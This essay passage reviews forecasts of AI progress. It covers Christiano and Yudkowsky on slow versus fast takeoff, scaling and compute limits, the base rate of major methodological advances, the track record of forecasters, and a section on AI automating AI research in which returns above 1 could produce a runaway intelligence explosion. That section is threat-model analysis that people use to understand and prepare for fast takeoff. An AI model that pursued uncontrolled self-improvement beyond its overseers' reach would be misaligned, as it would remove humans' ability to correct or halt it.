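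*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. If AI transforms the economy, Christiano expects the four-year doubling (19% a year) to come first, which would give governments some years of obvious warning. Although he argues for a slow takeoff, he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

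Yudkowsky answers that progress looks smooth only in hindsight, after someone finds a measure on which it was smooth. If an AI's ability triples every year, the rise from 5 to 15 on some scale might lead only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. He also expects regulation to keep moderately capable AI from showing up in economic figures, so output might barely change before something drastic happens. The slow adoption of AI in radiology and driving makes that part of his argument more plausible.

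Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange about the board game Go shows how much the apparent size of a jump depends on the measure. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor was about six years ahead of trend, measured in handicap stones, the head start a weaker player receives. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen this measure in hindsight. Christiano replied that the graph behind his estimate dated from 2014, but he also recalculated using Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the new one was some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of trend, which would just reach AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

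Christiano does not think this hurts his case, because very few people had been working on Go. The mathematical results of 2026 raise the same issue. A model already on sale could solve five of OpenAI's ten August problems, so AI companies had missed large gains in a field they were spending heavily on. But few people had been looking for these gains, so Christiano could say that people had neglected the search rather than the model.

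Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution. Humans have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have roughly four times as many as rhesus monkeys, yet only the step from chimpanzees to humans led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, so a small change could improve it enormously. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argues, so they would already have made any small change that improved it tenfold. AI Impacts' survey gives this reply some support, since large jumps were several times more common in features that were not a product's main purpose. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for usefulness should change the shape of the progress curve, but not that it must make the curve smooth.

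### Karpathy's forecast of larger versions of the same networks

Andrej Karpathy's forecast came out of his 2022 experiment with the 1989 zip code reader. He found the old network instantly familiar because it had layers of units and learned by backpropagation, like the networks he worked on every day, only much smaller. So he imagined someone in 2055, another 33 years ahead, looking back at 2022 in the same way.

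The visitor would find networks basically the same, but about ten million times larger and trained on about ten million times more data. A personal device could train the best model of 2022 in around a minute. Changing details of that model's design and training would roughly halve its error, and more data would help modestly, but further gains would need bigger computers. Hardly anyone would train a network for a particular task, because people could ask a huge one in English to do it.

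A ten-million-fold increase over 33 years is growth of 1.6-fold a year. If models and data both grew at that rate, training compute would rise by a factor of 10¹⁴, or 2.7-fold a year. Language models have recently grown much faster than that. The prediction about asking in English has also come true for many tasks, about three decades early.

However, "basically the same" is broad enough to cover convolutional networks, transformers and reasoning models, so Karpathy's forecast could be right even if the next decade brings several advances as important as those. We also can't infer much from the forecast about how capable the larger networks would be.

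The forecast also starts from a method that survived. The same extrapolation from the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, or from the hand-designed image features of 2005, would have been wrong. Neural networks have a much longer record of improving with size than either of those had, so extrapolating from them is less risky, though it could still be wrong. In 2025, after reasoning models had appeared, Karpathy himself still described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a decade away", according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

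### The case for a new approach

Two of the people most responsible for today's methods think larger versions will not be enough. One of them is Yann LeCun, who built the zip code reader. He left Meta to start AMI Labs and considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun wants to build world models, systems that predict how the physical world will change in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several sequences of actions and choose the one that reaches its goal. His design turns each scene into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next scene instead of predicting every pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree.

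LeCun has kept to this view through the results of 2026. In Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results, he said that AI could prove theorems while robots struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). According to a Korean report of the same event, he said that AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

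The remark about driving is true of language models but not of AI in general, since Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver. But these cars were built for one task, so they do not refute LeCun's claim that AI lacks a general understanding of the physical world. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with his claim, because models have to discover cause and effect in its games for themselves, and their scores rose steeply during 2026. However, the games are simple and take place on a screen.

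LeCun has also made his position harder to test by exempting mathematics and software. If he exempts each field once language models succeed in it, no result can count against him. A fair test would choose the task in advance, such as having a robot do chores in an unfamiliar kitchen, and then compare the two approaches.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero say their October 2026 study shows that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* Capsule networks also did well in early small-scale tests, so the more important question, on which LeCun's company depends, is whether the advantage grows on harder tasks.

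Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, argued in a November 2025 interview, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), that the field was returning to research. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. More data and compute would still help, he said, but would probably not repeat the leaps of the previous decade. In 2012, he and his colleagues had expected results to improve simply with faster chips and larger datasets. He said the main weakness of current models was that they generalise far worse than people do.

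The breakthroughs in mathematics came after Sutskever's interview and make it harder to argue that gains from existing methods were running out, although he never said that progress would stop. But a leap in mathematics may be narrower than it looks. The day after OpenAI's October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only exploit proof-checking software and artificial training data, with "no generality whatsoever". In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to tell which.

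Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company has also arranged access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform. Even a company founded on new research apparently expects to need a lot of compute.

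Even if AI needs a new approach, that approach could arrive soon and without a sudden leap. LeCun himself expects AI to develop gradually across many fields, which puts him closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky on speed. How soon a new approach arrives depends partly on who or what invents it. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptical view, in which current systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them. If that is wrong, today's models could help find their successors.

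### How often do large advances come?

Three advances stand out in the past fifteen years: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If such advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

Three in fifteen years is a rate of 0.2 a year, or two expected in ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2036 is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. If only one of the three counts, the chance is 49%.

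The higher figure comes partly from counting from AlexNet, because a period chosen to begin with an advance always contains at least one. If the true rate were one advance every fifteen years, a fifteen-year period that began with an advance would contain two on average, the initial one and one more. A forecaster who counted both would estimate twice the true rate, and so a 74% chance of at least one advance in the next ten years instead of 49%.

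Choosing the advances in hindsight is a bigger problem. People remember these three because of what followed, and whoever draws up the list can set the standard just low enough to include them. A rule chosen without reference to the list could be to count only methods that were followed by a lasting increase in the pace of progress. AlexNet and reasoning models pass, but the transformer may not, because Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that progress in language models sped up drastically after it.

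| What to count | Advances | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 in 15 years | 86% |
| All except AlexNet, which starts the clock | 2 in 15 years | 74% |
| All three, starting with the 1989 zip code reader but not counting it | 3 in 37 years | 56% |
| Only those followed by a faster pace, without AlexNet | 1 in 15 years | 49% |

The count may also be too low, because a method's importance can take years to become clear. In 2017 the transformer looked mainly like a way to translate with less computation, and a method from 2025 or 2026 may turn out to matter just as much. The estimate also rests on only three events, so even if everyone agreed on which events to count, a 95% interval for the chance of at least one more in ten years would run from 34% to more than 99%.

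Another advance as large as AlexNet within ten years is about as likely as not on the strictest count, and very likely on the loosest. These estimates cover only advances in methods, not their effects on jobs. Radiologists, for example, are still in demand after AlexNet.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate. The number of researchers has grown enormously since 2012, which should raise the rate, but the easiest ideas may already have been found, which would lower it. Compute, data and the use of AI in research could change the rate much more.

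### What if compute and data grow more slowly?

Training compute for language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, or 4.6-fold a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by 4.6 million.

Better chips can supply only a small part of this growth. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, and spending would have to grow 145,000-fold to supply the rest. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor would cost more than $1 trillion in about six years and $145 trillion in ten, which is more than the world produces in a year. So compute growth has to slow well before 2036 unless chips start to improve far faster.

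A slowdown would also reduce the gains from better methods. Suppose the advantage of a new design doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the transformer's did over the LSTM. At the old pace, ten years would multiply that advantage about a hundredfold. With 32-fold growth in compute, the advantage would grow less than threefold. It would also be harder for new methods to displace established ones, because a method that starts behind but improves faster with scale can overtake only after compute grows.

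Tighter budgets might also push researchers towards methods that need less compute, though the past cannot show how much they would find.

In some respects, text is a tighter limit than money. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people. Under the Chinchilla correction, text should grow with the square root of compute, so 4.6 million times the compute calls for more than 2,000 times as much text. Even 32 times the compute would call for almost six times as much.

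Reinforcement learning can get around a shortage of human-written text where a program can check the model's answers, because it then produces its own training data. The shortage is therefore less of a problem in mathematics and programming than in fields where only an expert can judge the result. Carefully filtered or machine-written text may help in those fields, but nobody knows how far it can replace new human writing.

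### AI that does AI research

AI could also speed up the research itself. In its study of Anthropic, METR attributes most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI. If AI takes over the research completely, each improvement would produce more or better AI researchers, so the next improvement would come sooner.

Whether this feedback runs away depends on the returns to research, which Epoch AI's review defines by how much more efficient software becomes when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. In general, returns of r mean that each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ.

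The threshold is 1. To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research done per month. Research also gets harder, because each further doubling of efficiency takes more total effort than the last. With returns of 1, the two effects cancel exactly. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
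|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, the doublings get so short that an unlimited number would fit into about three and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but it could still go very far first. In the first row, AI research keeps improving the software, but more and more slowly.

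Published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1. Many are based on software improving threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. Using that figure would roughly double the estimated returns in the simplest calculation, since ln 10 is about twice ln 3, and would make an explosion look more likely.

However, all these estimates come from a period of rapidly growing compute. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at larger scale, the estimates count gains from compute as gains from research. Suppose the estimated returns to research are 2, but three quarters of the progress, measured in logarithms, came from growing compute budgets. With a fixed supply of chips, the returns would be only 0.5, and the feedback would fade.

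Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips could have far more ideas than they could try.

AI researchers might get around this bottleneck by discovering another method that scales as well as the transformer, or many small improvements that work at any size. They might also improve training data and practice problems for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. Ho doubts that such gains are easy to find, because people would probably have found them already, but he admits that a vast number of expert-level AI researchers might do better. He leans against an explosion but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year.

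Yudkowsky thinks past rates of progress are a poor guide because human minds set them. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year every 31 seconds. If thinking were the only constraint, it would finish 18 months of work on a new generation of chips in 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would not speed up nearly as much, which is the bottleneck argument again. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the acceleration should build visibly. METR's findings about Anthropic fit that reply so far, but they come from a period when people still directed the research and compute was still growing.

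### How forecasters have done

AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so nobody can yet score predictions of when it will, but the failure of past predictions is not encouraging. An analysis of 95 AI timeline forecasts, cited by Sarma and colleagues, could not distinguish expert forecasts from non-expert ones, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

The most recent large survey of AI researchers in their review dates from 2023, before reasoning models.

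| Median forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

A well-informed group should not need to move its forecast by 13 years in one year, so at least the earlier forecast deserved little confidence. The 2023 answers to the two questions were also 69 years apart, although it is hard to see why people would keep the last jobs for so long once machines were better at every task. Slow adoption could explain part of the gap. Rewording a question can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

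Estimates from prediction websites and from models of compute growth have also moved earlier. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made an influential forecast by comparing the compute needed for AI with estimates for the brain. Its median was around 2050. Epoch AI's review suggests that this may have been more than a decade too late because the forecast underestimated progress in software. But in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate later, from about 2027 to about 2030.

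Shorter forecasts are easier to score. In their debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. It happened in July 2025. Both had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by about two to one, which is weak evidence for his whole view of technological progress.

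Other forecasts missed in both directions.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | First driverless service for the general public in 2020, in one city | Expected too much |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | About 10% more US radiologists ten years later | Expected too much |
| Hao, 2019: the era of deep learning may soon end | Deep networks still lead | Expected too little |
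| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year | About 40 hours by November | Expected too little |
| Researchers in 2026: models that cannot write out their reasoning pass 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in the same year | Expected too little |

The forecasts that predicted too much were about jobs and driving, while those that predicted too little were about how well models would do on tests. These few memorable misses aren't a fair sample, but they fit the gap between capabilities and their use.

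Sarma and colleagues therefore put little weight on specific dates and more on trends in compute and investment. Language models drafted most of their review and staff checked it, so its judgements deserve the same scrutiny as any other forecast. They recommend deciding in advance which observations would change a plan. For example, they say planners should reconsider any scenario that puts AGI far in the future if an AI system completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, is about one working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model will reach a month of work during 2027, though it would still be far from completing such projects reliably.
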